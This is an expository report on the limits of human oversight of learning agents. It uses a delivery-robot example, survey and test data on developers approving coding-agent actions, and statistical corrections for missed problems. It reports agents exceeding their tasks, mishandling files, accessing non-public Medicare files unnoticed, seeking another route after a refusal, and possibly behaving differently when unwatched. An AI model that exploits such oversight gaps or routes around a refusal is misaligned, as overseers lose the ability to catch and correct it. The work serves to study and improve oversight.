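| 60 cm | 1 in 2,000 | 78% | 0 | +0.02 |
| 40 cm | 1 in 500 | 37% | −0.05 | +0.03 |

The robot tries 80 cm, saves time and gets no complaint, so its estimate for the shorter gap rises above its estimate for the old one. This first change is an improvement. The robot then tries 60 cm, and the same thing happens. At this distance the extra time saved is no longer worth the extra danger, but the robot has a 78% chance of making 500 trips without finding out.

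The robot has a 72% chance of completing all 1,500 trips at the first three distances without a crash. If it does, the log will contain no stops or crashes, even though the crash risk is by then 16 times higher than at the start, and the robot will estimate that 40 cm is worth trying.

The log provides very little evidence that 60 cm is safe. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 32,000, the chance of 500 trips without a crash would be 98%. At the true risk of 1 in 2,000 it is still 78%, so the absence of a crash barely distinguishes the two. By the rule of three, after 500 trips without a crash we can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 1 in 167. Showing that it is below 1 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 crash-free trips at 60 cm, and the 1,000 trips at wider gaps wouldn't count towards them.

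Pooling all the trips gives a misleadingly low bound of 1 in 500. An engineer might easily do this, since the software's name and purpose haven't changed. The shuttle briefing that cited 112 flights without dangerous foam damage contained a similar mistake, because the ramp's design had changed over those flights.

### When the supervisor's standard moves too

A supervisor with a fixed standard would break this chain. If she stopped every pass closer than 75 cm, the robot would be penalised the first time it passed at 60 cm.

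Suppose instead that she stops a pass only if it is more than 25 cm closer than the passes she is used to. At first she is used to 100 cm, so her limit is 75 cm and she allows a pass at 80 cm. After 500 trips she is used to 80 cm and her limit has fallen to 55 cm, so she allows 60 cm. After another 500 her limit is 35 cm, and she allows 40 cm. She would have stopped a robot that went straight from 100 cm to 60 cm, but she doesn't stop one that gets there in two steps, because her limit depends on the passes she has become used to.

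This kind of miss is hard to detect. By the standard she started with, all 500 passes at 60 cm were problems. But if an engineer now asked her to review the footage with full attention and plenty of time, she would mark none of them. She would seem to have missed nothing, because her review would rely on the same drifted standard as her supervision. If a problem is defined as behaviour she would have stopped under ideal conditions, the definition therefore needs to specify the date of the judgement it relies on, or use a written standard that doesn't change with her.

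Feynman found that the standard for the shuttle's main engines had shifted in this way. The US aviation regulator treats a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA limited one set of blades to 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power running, even though the earliest known cracks had appeared at that point. Some argued that only a completely fractured blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

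The standard for a learning program's behaviour can shift too. RIFT, the method that penalises a robot for departing from its starting policy, limits drift as long as the starting policy stays the same. If engineers begin each round of training from the policy that the last round produced, small changes can add up to a policy far from the original.

It is uncertain whether a supervisor's standard would move as much as in the example. Drift is plausible because people judging a pass against a remembered distance have no fixed reference. But close passes become more common as the robot shortens its gap, and in research on rare targets, people tend to catch a larger share of problems when they are common. Concept change could have the opposite effect. People widen a category when its clear members become rare, and if the reverse also holds, a supervisor who sees many close passes would narrow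 her idea of a problem and stop fewer of them.

### How far the comparison holds

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on the site Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's term to the gradual, widespread over-reliance on the output of large language models, especially in systems that act on it. He warns that the industry risks repeating the cultural failures behind Challenger. The programmer Willison (2025) endorsed the essay in a post of the same name. Willison had been worrying about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads, and wondered whether anyone would care about it before it caused a headline-grabbing loss.

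In both accounts, as in Vaughan's, people and companies do the normalizing. Applying the idea to a learning algorithm is a further step, and her explanation contains several reasons to doubt it. Vaughan attributes NASA's drift to three conditions that reinforced one another. Engineers and managers came to share the belief that the damage was harmless. Budgets and schedules put pressure on them to keep flying. The officials responsible for oversight depended on the project teams for information, so they tended to confirm decisions the teams had already made.

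Unlike the O-ring engineers, an algorithm has no shared beliefs, colleagues or career. The engineers also had evidence of danger, which they measured and explained away. The robot's learning program has no such evidence to misinterpret, because a close pass gets the same label in the log as a wide one. This is closer to the case of the shuttle flights without images.

An algorithm also doesn't become committed to its earlier decisions, whereas Vaughan points out that people find it harder to reverse a course of action once others know about it. In the example, a single crash in 500 trips at 60 cm would lower the robot's average reward by 0.08, four times what it gained from the shorter gap, and a program that learned from averages would go back to a wider gap. It would correct itself faster than NASA did, but only after a crash. The supervisor may not recover so quickly. After Challenger,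 NASA made many changes and then undid some of them, and Vaughan reports that a new run of successful missions revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle.

Some parts of her account carry over. The reward for saving time works like schedule pressure, since it favours the shorter gap on every trip, while harm rarely results. An engineer who sees only labels depends on the supervisor's judgement, much as NASA's reviewers depended on the project teams. The comparison therefore works best for the whole arrangement of supervisor, engineer, company and robot, because the people normalize the behaviour and the learning program then makes the robot repeat it more often.

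This pattern can also be over-diagnosed. Accidents draw attention to the drifts that ended badly, and Vaughan notes that hindsight obscures the mistakes an organisation avoided. NASA grounded the shuttle for problems it regarded as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. Loosening a standard is also often sensible, as when the robot reduced its gap from 100 cm to 80 cm. The shorter gap was better because of its true crash risk, but the first 500 trips without intervention were far too few to establish that risk.

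Experiments have tested parts of this loop separately. In Dillon and Tinsley's scenarios, nothing learned from the people who took more risk. The Road Runner agent learned to exploit its overseer's blind spot, but the overseer was a program whose standard stayed fixed until the researchers retrained it. The EIL researchers asked their expert to be consistent, which discourages drift, and the LfDI researchers decided in advance how their supervisor's tolerance would grow.

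None of these studies shows the full loop, in which a person's standard loosens because of what the agent does while the agent learns from that person's silence. A direct test would have to run longer than the usual session of a few minutes or hours. It would also need a second group of judges who had never watched the agent to rate the early and late footage in random order by the same standard.

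## People who supervise coding and computer-use agents

Most robot experiments last minutes or hours, but many programmers now supervise a software agent every working day. A *coding agent* is a language model that can use tools to read files, run commands and change programs. A *computer-use agent* operates a web browser or desktop in a similar way. Much of the usage data concerns Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

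### What silence means in each arrangement

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers oversee agents in at least four ways: they set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, monitor it as it runs, and review the result. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before running a command or modifying a file. Users could also switch off all the prompts. In March 2026 Anthropic added "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and blocks the ones it classifies as risky. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions.

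| Arrangement | What the supervisor does | What a lack of objection can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Approves or refuses each action in advance | She judged the action safe, or clicked out of habit |
| Automatic approval | Nothing, unless the agent or a checking program asks | No person looked at the action |
| Interruption | Stops the agent while it works | She was content, was waiting to see what happened, or had left the screen |
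| Review afterwards | Reads or tests the finished work | The result looked right, whatever the agent did on the way |

A permission prompt has an advantage over a stop button because the agent waits for as long as the supervisor needs, and the log records her deliberate approval. But she may still be unable to tell what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Since all the reports describe agents mishandling files, they don't show how often review works.

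Review afterwards has the opposite weakness. The supervisor can see the finished program, but the code may not show whether the agent read a file of passwords while writing it.

People are still the main check on many agents in use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues. In that study, 74% of the systems relied primarily on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

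### How often people refuse

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands deserved a refusal. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Users do sometimes object, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents, but a plan is easier to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder.

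Many users let their agents run commands without asking. In June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. In all, 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Clicking "don't ask again" also approves later commands that the user will never see.

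Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Their repeated approvals may therefore reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust in the agent.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to approve actions this way (61%, against 67% of the rest), and the difference could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their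 agents did.

Developers who knew of the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample doesn't represent all developers, and the answers are self-reported, though respondents had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

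### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) showed how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A *turn* is the stretch from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

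Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve every action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. Moray and Inagaki defended this kind of monitoring. The high rejection rate for plans fits Anthropic's interpretation, because a wrong plan can waste an hour while most individual commands are harmless.

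The same figures could also mean that users were supervising less carefully. Anyone with 750 sessions in the study had signed up within the previous five months, and so averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have differed from casual ones from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the product's default settings push newcomers towards approving each action. The Decoder's reading of the data was that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

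The reasons people interrupt agents are more informative than how often they do it. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is that the agent was about to do something dangerous. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Dangerous commands may be rarer than misunderstandings. But a person who watches for wasted effort, as the *Q-OIL* participants did with their simulated robot, can interrupt often and still miss a harmful action that advances the task.

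Independent data from real coding sessions suggest the same. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns and pushed back against the agent's response after about 46% of prompts. These rates were similar whether users wrote code with the agent or left all of it to the agent, even though a security scanner flagged about three times as many new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote everything (0.47, compared with 0.15 in collaborative work).

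The evidence suggests that experienced users have become better at noticing when work is going in the wrong direction but scrutinise individual actions less. In the survey, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more without close review, and they used no more safeguards. An interruption also comes later than a refusal, so someone watching an agent can't stop a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

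Records of interruptions, like the records of takeovers in the study of Tesla owners, leave out the moments when somebody should have stepped in and didn't. Some of those moments fall in very long turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. That is long enough for the vigilance decrement to set in, if the person is watching at all. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one participant described scrolling through YouTube while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked in the background.

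### What people catch when researchers know the answer

To estimate a catch rate, researchers need to know which of the agent's actions or results are wrong. They knew this in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues and in three others. Anthropic tested permission prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people from outside the software industry. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested people who reviewed the finished work of a computer-use agent.

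| Study | Supervisors | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One clearly dangerous command among routine prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people who approved every action | Seven actions that went beyond the task | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with basic Python or better | Defects that passed the visible tests | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 employees of a technology firm | Wrong answers to research questions | 39–65%, depending on the display |

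In Anthropic's test, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each session with a dangerous command, which never ran. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published this result to support its new default. The testers had little reason to be careful, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. They also knew they were being evaluated, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click. A developer protecting her own files might do better than 13.6%, but she would also see more prompts in a working week than a tester sees in one session.

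If the figure did hold for real users, an approval would be weak evidence that a command was safe. If people also refuse 3% of harmless commands, the likelihood ratio from the delivery-robot example is 0.864/0.97, or 0.89, so an approval barely lowers the odds that the command was dangerous. After 50 prompts the ratio rises to 0.98, and an engineer learns almost nothing from an approval.

Yan's participants did much better. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email and travel, 11 of them necessary for the tasks. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unnecessary actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.43, close to that of the delivery robot's supervisor. Each prompt explained the action in plain language, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. The low-prevalence effect also had little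 chance to appear, because 39% of the actions were ones to block. Anthropic's testers met one bad command among many routine ones, which is closer to everyday use.

People probably didn't mind some of the actions that Yan counted as overreach. When asked about every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the phone call, the share of actions blocked rises to 68%.

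Two other groups in Yan's study saw fewer prompts. In one, a model selected which actions needed approval. It sent all seven that went beyond the task to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of these. People in the other group first wrote their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40%, although 81% of their rules required the assistant to ask them each time. When prompted about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time. Yan did not assign everyone to this group at random, and the cause of its weaker result is unclear, but the rules did not make people stricter when a prompt appeared.

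Dissanayake and colleagues found that programming skill helped people catch defects. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, which counts against the idea that people learn to supervise an agent well by using it a lot.

People seemed to check the agent's work better for a short time after seeing it fail. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is at most weak evidence that one success can quickly restore trust.

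According to the keyboard logs from that experiment, people spent 62% of the time without typing in tasks where they fixed the hidden defect, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. The tasks where they fixed it also took nearly twice as long, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Not typing was therefore associated with careful checking in this case, probably because people were reading the code. A log that recorded only activity would make the better supervisors look less engaged.

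In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve participants reviewed answers that an agent had found on the web. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text with linked evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed reasonable. The ranking of the displays is uncertain because the study was small and each display was tested with different questions. Participants were told to decide whether each answer was correct, so someone who only glances at a result might catch fewer errors.

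In a follow-up study with twelve new participants, a display that combined the checklist with the full record of steps made little difference to accuracy (77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary display). But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it when they used the combined display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The combined display would have misled an engineer who used supervisors' confidence to decide which approvals to trust.

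### A silence that lasted for weeks

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI didn't learn of it until August, so for at least six weeks the company had no objection on record. If an engineer there had sorted the June sessions in July by whether anyone had complained, this one would have been classed as acceptable.

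If nobody examines a session, six weeks without intervention is no better evidence that the agent behaved acceptably than six minutes. A longer period is stronger evidence only if it gives somebody a real chance to find a problem, for example because an auditor checks a portal's access records every month.

### Which records reach training

In its August post, Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data for training and analysis. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of auto mode. It does show that sessions can contain serious harm even when a human approves the actions.

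Anthropic does not say in that post whether it treats an approved command or an uninterrupted turn as an example of good behaviour. It could train on the sessions in other ways, such as by having a model grade them. The independent studies of developers, many of whom use Codex or GitHub Copilot, don't examine what the companies do with the records, so the question is also open for those tools.

If approvals served as labels, then with a catch rate of 13.6%, about 86% of the dangerous commands would be labelled "acceptable". A program trained on those labels could then classify every command as safe, as with the delivery robot's blind corner.

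Refusals would be more informative, but they can also mislead. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies permission. If the user refuses one command and then approves another with the same effect, the log contains both a refusal and an approval for what is in practice the same action.

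## Ways to learn more from a stretch without intervention

A problem the supervisor misses leaves no trace in the log, unlike a refused command, so learning more from a stretch without intervention means collecting other evidence. An employer can test the supervisor, record whether she is watching, have someone look at the footage again, or change how she works. An engineer can also adjust the learning algorithm to allow for the problems she probably missed.

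### Planting problems

Airports have the same difficulty, because a screener who overlooks a knife in a bag rarely finds out. Many airports use *threat image projection*, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons and bombs to the scans of 1–4% of bags. When a screener reports an item, the screen immediately shows whether it was fake. Her hit rate, the share of the fake items that she reports, is used to estimate how often she catches real ones.

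The delivery robot's employer could do something similar by adding a simulated cyclist to the video feed. Anthropic used the same method in its test of permission prompts, planting a command that never ran.

Suppose the employer plants 20 problems and the supervisor stops 12, so her catch rate is about 60%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If she then makes 12 justified stops in 1,000 real manoeuvres, the best estimate is 12/0.6 = 20 problems in total, with a range of 15 to 33. The table shows how the range narrows with more planted problems if she always stops 60% of them.

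| Planted problems | 95% interval for the catch rate | Problems implied by 12 justified stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36–81% | 15–33 |
| 50 | 45–74% | 16–27 |
| 100 | 50–70% | 17–24 |
| 400 | 55–65% | 19–22 |

These ranges allow only for uncertainty about the catch rate. The 12 stops are also a small sample of the robot's behaviour, and allowing for that widens the first range to a long-run rate of roughly 10 to 39 problems per 1,000 manoeuvres.

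The best evidence that planted problems measure something real comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Screeners who scored higher on these images also did better in the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them.

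But they caught a smaller share of the real items, 79% on average, than of the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on planted images shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real threats. If the same is true of the robot's supervisor, her score overstates the share of real problems she catches, so the estimated number of problems is too low.

One likely reason is that planted images can look artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for items projected among loose things in a tray and 8% for items projected into a bag. A simulated cyclist could stand out in a video feed for similar reasons.

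Planting problems also makes them more common, and people catch a larger share of common targets than of rare ones. Twenty planted problems would double the number that the delivery robot's supervisor meets in 1,000 manoeuvres. In the laboratory data from Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate falls by about 14 percentage points when targets become ten times as common, so doubling the problems would make the test overstate her usual catch rate by about 4 points. If the robot improved until it made one problem manoeuvre in 1,000, the same 20 planted problems would make problems 21 times as common, and the test would overstate her catch rate by about 18 points. The test therefore shows less about how she performs without planted problems as the robot improves.

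People may catch more of the real problems for as long as their employer keeps planting extra ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for rare letters and mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, with feedback after each. People then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays, and in one experiment the share rose from 68% to 76%.

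The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When people searched for Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets guided people's eyes towards similar shapes rather than making them search more thoroughly. An employer who plants only stalls would learn nothing about how often the supervisor catches close passes, and would probably not help her to catch them. Testing each type of problem separately takes many more planted events, because a few of each type give only a rough estimate. If she stops three out of five, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from 15% to 95%.

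### Counting silence only when someone is watching

A camera can show when the supervisor is looking at the screen. Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor watches 700 of the 1,000 manoeuvres, and problems are equally common whether she is watching or not.

| | Manoeuvres | Problems | Problems she stops | Chance of a problem after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 700 | 14 | 12 | 0.3% |
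| Not watching | 300 | 6 | 0 | 2% |

The supervisor catches 86% of problems while she is watching and none otherwise, or 60% overall. An engineer who discards the 300 unwatched manoeuvres keeps about 70% of those without an intervention and removes six of the eight missed problems. This improves the labels a great deal and requires only a camera, though a supervisor may not like being filmed.

If a camera shows that nobody was watching during 300 of a robot's 1,000 manoeuvres, discarding those 300 doesn't strengthen the evidence about the robot's problem rate. For a log without any stops, the upper bound on that rate is 3/(nd), where n is the number of manoeuvres and d is the chance that a problem would have led to a stop. Discarding the unwatched manoeuvres lowers n to 700 but raises d from 60% to 86%, so the bound stays at about 0.5%. The camera does remove the worry that nobody was there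 at all, which otherwise limits what even a very long record can show.

A supervisor can look at the screen without paying attention. In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues, more than a quarter of the drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. Gaze data can therefore justify discounting a stretch without intervention as evidence if the supervisor was looking away, but they can't show that she approved of what she saw.

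A robot could also change what it does when nobody is watching. *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) gives the example of a household robot that has learned to put cups away but is looking for a faster method. If it experiments while its owner is out, it may break glass.

For each situation, the robot's program records which actions the person has seen and which count as approved because they have received more positive than negative feedback. While she is watching, the robot tries an action she hasn't seen about half the time, and otherwise prefers an approved one. While she is away, it chooses only approved actions if it has any for that situation. She gives positive feedback by pressing a "Good" button, so an action can't become approved just because she didn't object to it.

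Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested the program on a robot that pushed a cup across a table to a target near the edge. In simulation, when the person watched only two sessions of ten attempts, the robot's total reward over 100 attempts was 44% higher than with an earlier method that ignored attention. The advantage was 26% when she watched half the time and 6% when she always watched.

The test with people was less conclusive. Ten participants supervised a real robot, five with each method, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant, either during the session or in simulated continuations of it. The researchers also decided in advance when participants could watch, and sent them behind a curtain at other times. A robot that has to judge for itself whether someone is watching will sometimes be wrong, and might then experiment unsupervised.

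### Other reactions to a robot's mistakes

A supervisor may show disapproval, for example by frowning, long before she intervenes. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) filmed 11 people teaching a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance. The robot made deliberate mistakes, and coders counted people's reactions each time it performed the moves for one limb.

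| Average number of reactions per demonstration | Correct moves | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Frowns | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Head shakes | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Lowered eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Smiles | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Glances away | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Frowns and head shakes were better signals than smiles, which also became more common when the robot made a mistake. Three of the 11 people barely reacted, even to mistakes they later reported. Another person frowned, sighed and looked away twice, then told the robot it had done the dance correctly. A program that treated every glance away as inattention would be wrong when people looked away because they had seen a mistake.

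A robot could use such reactions to detect when a supervisor notices a poor manoeuvre and tolerates it, but they can't help with problems she doesn't notice. Hayes and colleagues counted a demonstration as a mistake only if the participant identified it as one, so their figures describe reactions to mistakes that people noticed.

### Correcting the loss

An engineer who knows what share of problems the supervisor catches can correct for the misses on average, even if nobody can tell which manoeuvres without an intervention were problems. The learning methods described earlier don't do this. RIFT instead keeps the learned policy close to a starting policy, and Korkmaz and Bıyık's model of intervention in MILE has no term for inattention.

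A program that learns from labels usually minimises a *loss*, a number that measures how far its prediction is from the label. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out a replacement loss for labels that are sometimes wrong. Write P for the loss if the manoeuvre was a problem and A for the loss if it was acceptable. In terms of the catch rate d and the false-stop rate f, the program then uses

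- [(1 − f)P − (1 − d)A]/(d − f) for a manoeuvre that the supervisor stopped;
- [dA − fP]/(d − f) for one that she did not stop.

With d = 60% and f = 1%, these come to 1.68P − 0.68A and 1.02A − 0.02P. A real problem gets the first value 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, which averages to exactly P. Over many manoeuvres, the program therefore learns as though every label were right.

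Natarajan and colleagues also showed that changing the decision threshold is enough in some cases. Normally a program would class a situation as dangerous if the supervisor stopped more than half of the manoeuvres there. With the same two error rates, the right threshold is (d + f)/2, or 30.5%, so the blind corner from the earlier example, where the supervisor stops about 48% of manoeuvres, would count as dangerous.

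On artificial data, the methods classified more than 88% of cases correctly even when 40% of the training labels were wrong. They take little compute, but the correction magnifies chance variation as d approaches f. If people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones, each refusal gets about nine times the normal weight, so a few unusual refusals could largely determine what the program learns.

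The engineer also needs to know d and f. Natarajan and colleagues chose their settings by trying several values and checking the results on data they had set aside. Data set aside from a robot's log would contain missed problems too, so planted problems are a better source for d.

### When misses are not random

The corrected loss assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the manoeuvre was a problem, so it doesn't account for some problems being easier to miss than others.

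Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, made the same kind of assumption for data in which only some positive cases are labelled, such as a log whose only confirmed problems are the justified stops. They assumed that the labelled cases are a random sample of the positive ones, which justifies dividing a program's estimates by d. The same division would correct RLIF's penalty, which *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* found to shrink in proportion to the misses.

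With a further assumption, one can estimate d from the log itself. If the robot always goes wrong at one particular kerb, the share of manoeuvres there that the supervisor stops is her catch rate. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls the usual assumptions in this field very strong, including the one that labelled cases are a random sample. It proposes a weaker assumption, that selection is random only among cases with the same relevant attributes.

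For the robot, this would mean a separate catch rate for each type of problem. In the earlier example of two delivery routes, dividing each route's penalty by its own catch rate gives the true values, 0.05 for the route with parked vans and 0.10 for the one with pushchairs, and ranks the two routes correctly.

The employer would have to measure both catch rates. If the supervisor stopped 18 of 20 planted stalls and 6 of 20 planted close passes, the corrected penalty would lie between 0.046 and 0.066 for the vans and between 0.055 and 0.25 for the pushchairs. Forty planted problems would probably be enough to show which route was worse, but not with certainty.

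Bekker and colleagues propose a way to learn even when the engineer doesn't fully understand why some cases have labels and others don't. No method of this kind helps with a type of problem that the supervisor never catches, because its catch rate and logged penalty are both zero, and dividing one by the other can't recover the true penalty.

### Looking at the footage again

A reviewer who replays the footage can find problems the supervisor missed, because he can pause and rewind. But watching all of it takes as long as the original session. Checking a random 100 of the 978 manoeuvres without an intervention is quicker, but there is a 42% chance that the sample includes none of the eight missed problems. He would do better to check the closest passes first, if the robot's sensors recorded distances.

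A complete review can also measure the supervisor's catch rate, the way ecologists estimate a population by catching animals twice. Suppose a reviewer watches footage that stops just before each intervention, so he can't tell where the supervisor stepped in. He finds 12 problems, nine of which she had stopped, so her catch rate appears to be 75%. If she made 12 justified stops in total, the estimated number of problems is 16.

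This is too optimistic if some problems are hard for everybody to see. If four of the robot's 20 problems happened at the edge of the camera's view, both people would miss them, and each person's true catch rate would be 60%. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* distinguishes misses caused by bad luck from misses that recur when people see the same display again. If each person misses 40% of targets by chance, both will miss 16% of them. In the robot's example both miss 25%, because neither person sees the four problems at the edge of the camera's view.

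Engineers can also simulate what would have happened if events had gone slightly differently, as Volvo did after the Tempe crash. For the delivery robot, they could replay a close pass with the cyclist arriving a little earlier or riding a little nearer the kerb. If the robot hit the cyclist in 30 of 100 versions, they could give the pass 30% of the penalty for a crash instead of none. They could also test whether the robot would have yielded when the supervisor stopped it needlessly. Simulation can expose near misses that looked fine at the time, but the results depend on how realistically the simulated cyclist behaves.

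### Relabelling old behaviour with a newer policy

After more corrections, a robot's policy may choose better actions for an old stretch without intervention. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) uses this idea in a method called SeRA. SeRA saves copies of the policy during training, then computes what each later copy would do in an old situation where nobody corrected the robot. If there are at least ten later copies and their choices closely agree, the latest copy's choice becomes the new label. If they disagree, SeRA ignores that step.

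The new label may also be wrong, so training makes any action in a region around it more likely, not just the label itself. The region extends as far as the robot's original action. If the robot once passed a cyclist at 60 cm and its later copies choose 100 cm as the new label, the region runs from 60 to 140 cm.

Li and colleagues compared SeRA with a method that learns only from corrections and with others that copy some or all of the robot's uncorrected actions. The table gives success rates on three of their five simulated tasks.

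| Task | Corrections only | IWR (copies all uncorrected actions) | Sirius (skips those just before a takeover) | SeRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 58% | 41% | 35% | 80% |
| Placing a square nut on a peg | 92% | 70% | 77% | 96% |
| Three-piece assembly | 94% | 65% | 62% | 98% |

Copying uncorrected actions produced a worse policy than ignoring them, which is direct evidence against treating an action as a good example because nobody corrected it. But when all the methods trained on the same stored data, copying helped on one of the five tasks, in which two arms lift an object together.

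In a test where a real robot had to pick two tomatoes and put them in a bowl, SeRA, which needed no extra human work, succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 40% for learning from corrections only. A version that used partial human corrections but no relabelling reached 60%, though with so few trials the gap between 60% and 80% could be due to chance.

Without the check for agreement, success on the assembly task fell from 99% to 10% when the methods trained on stored data. But as Li and colleagues acknowledge, agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, because later copies can share the same error.

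This limitation is serious when a supervisor misses a problem. If the delivery robot's supervisor never stops a pass at 60 cm, the later copies are trained without any correction towards leaving more room, and they may all choose 60 cm too. The region around the label then shrinks to nothing, and the program trains the robot to repeat exactly what it did before. The experiments in simulation couldn't reveal this, because the simulated teacher knew the best action and, whenever it was monitoring, stepped in if the robot strayed too far from it.

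### Asking for approval

The supervisor's silence would be easier to interpret if she had to approve what she saw. But approving all 1,000 manoeuvres in five hours would mean pressing a button every 18 seconds. In the tests of coding agents, Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, which suggests she would soon press the button out of habit.

Asking about only a random sample of manoeuvres would take less of her time. If the robot's software asked about 50 in a session, she would answer one question every six minutes. Her answers would identify about one problem at most, but prompt replies would show that she was there, which is useful to know when a long record contains no stops.

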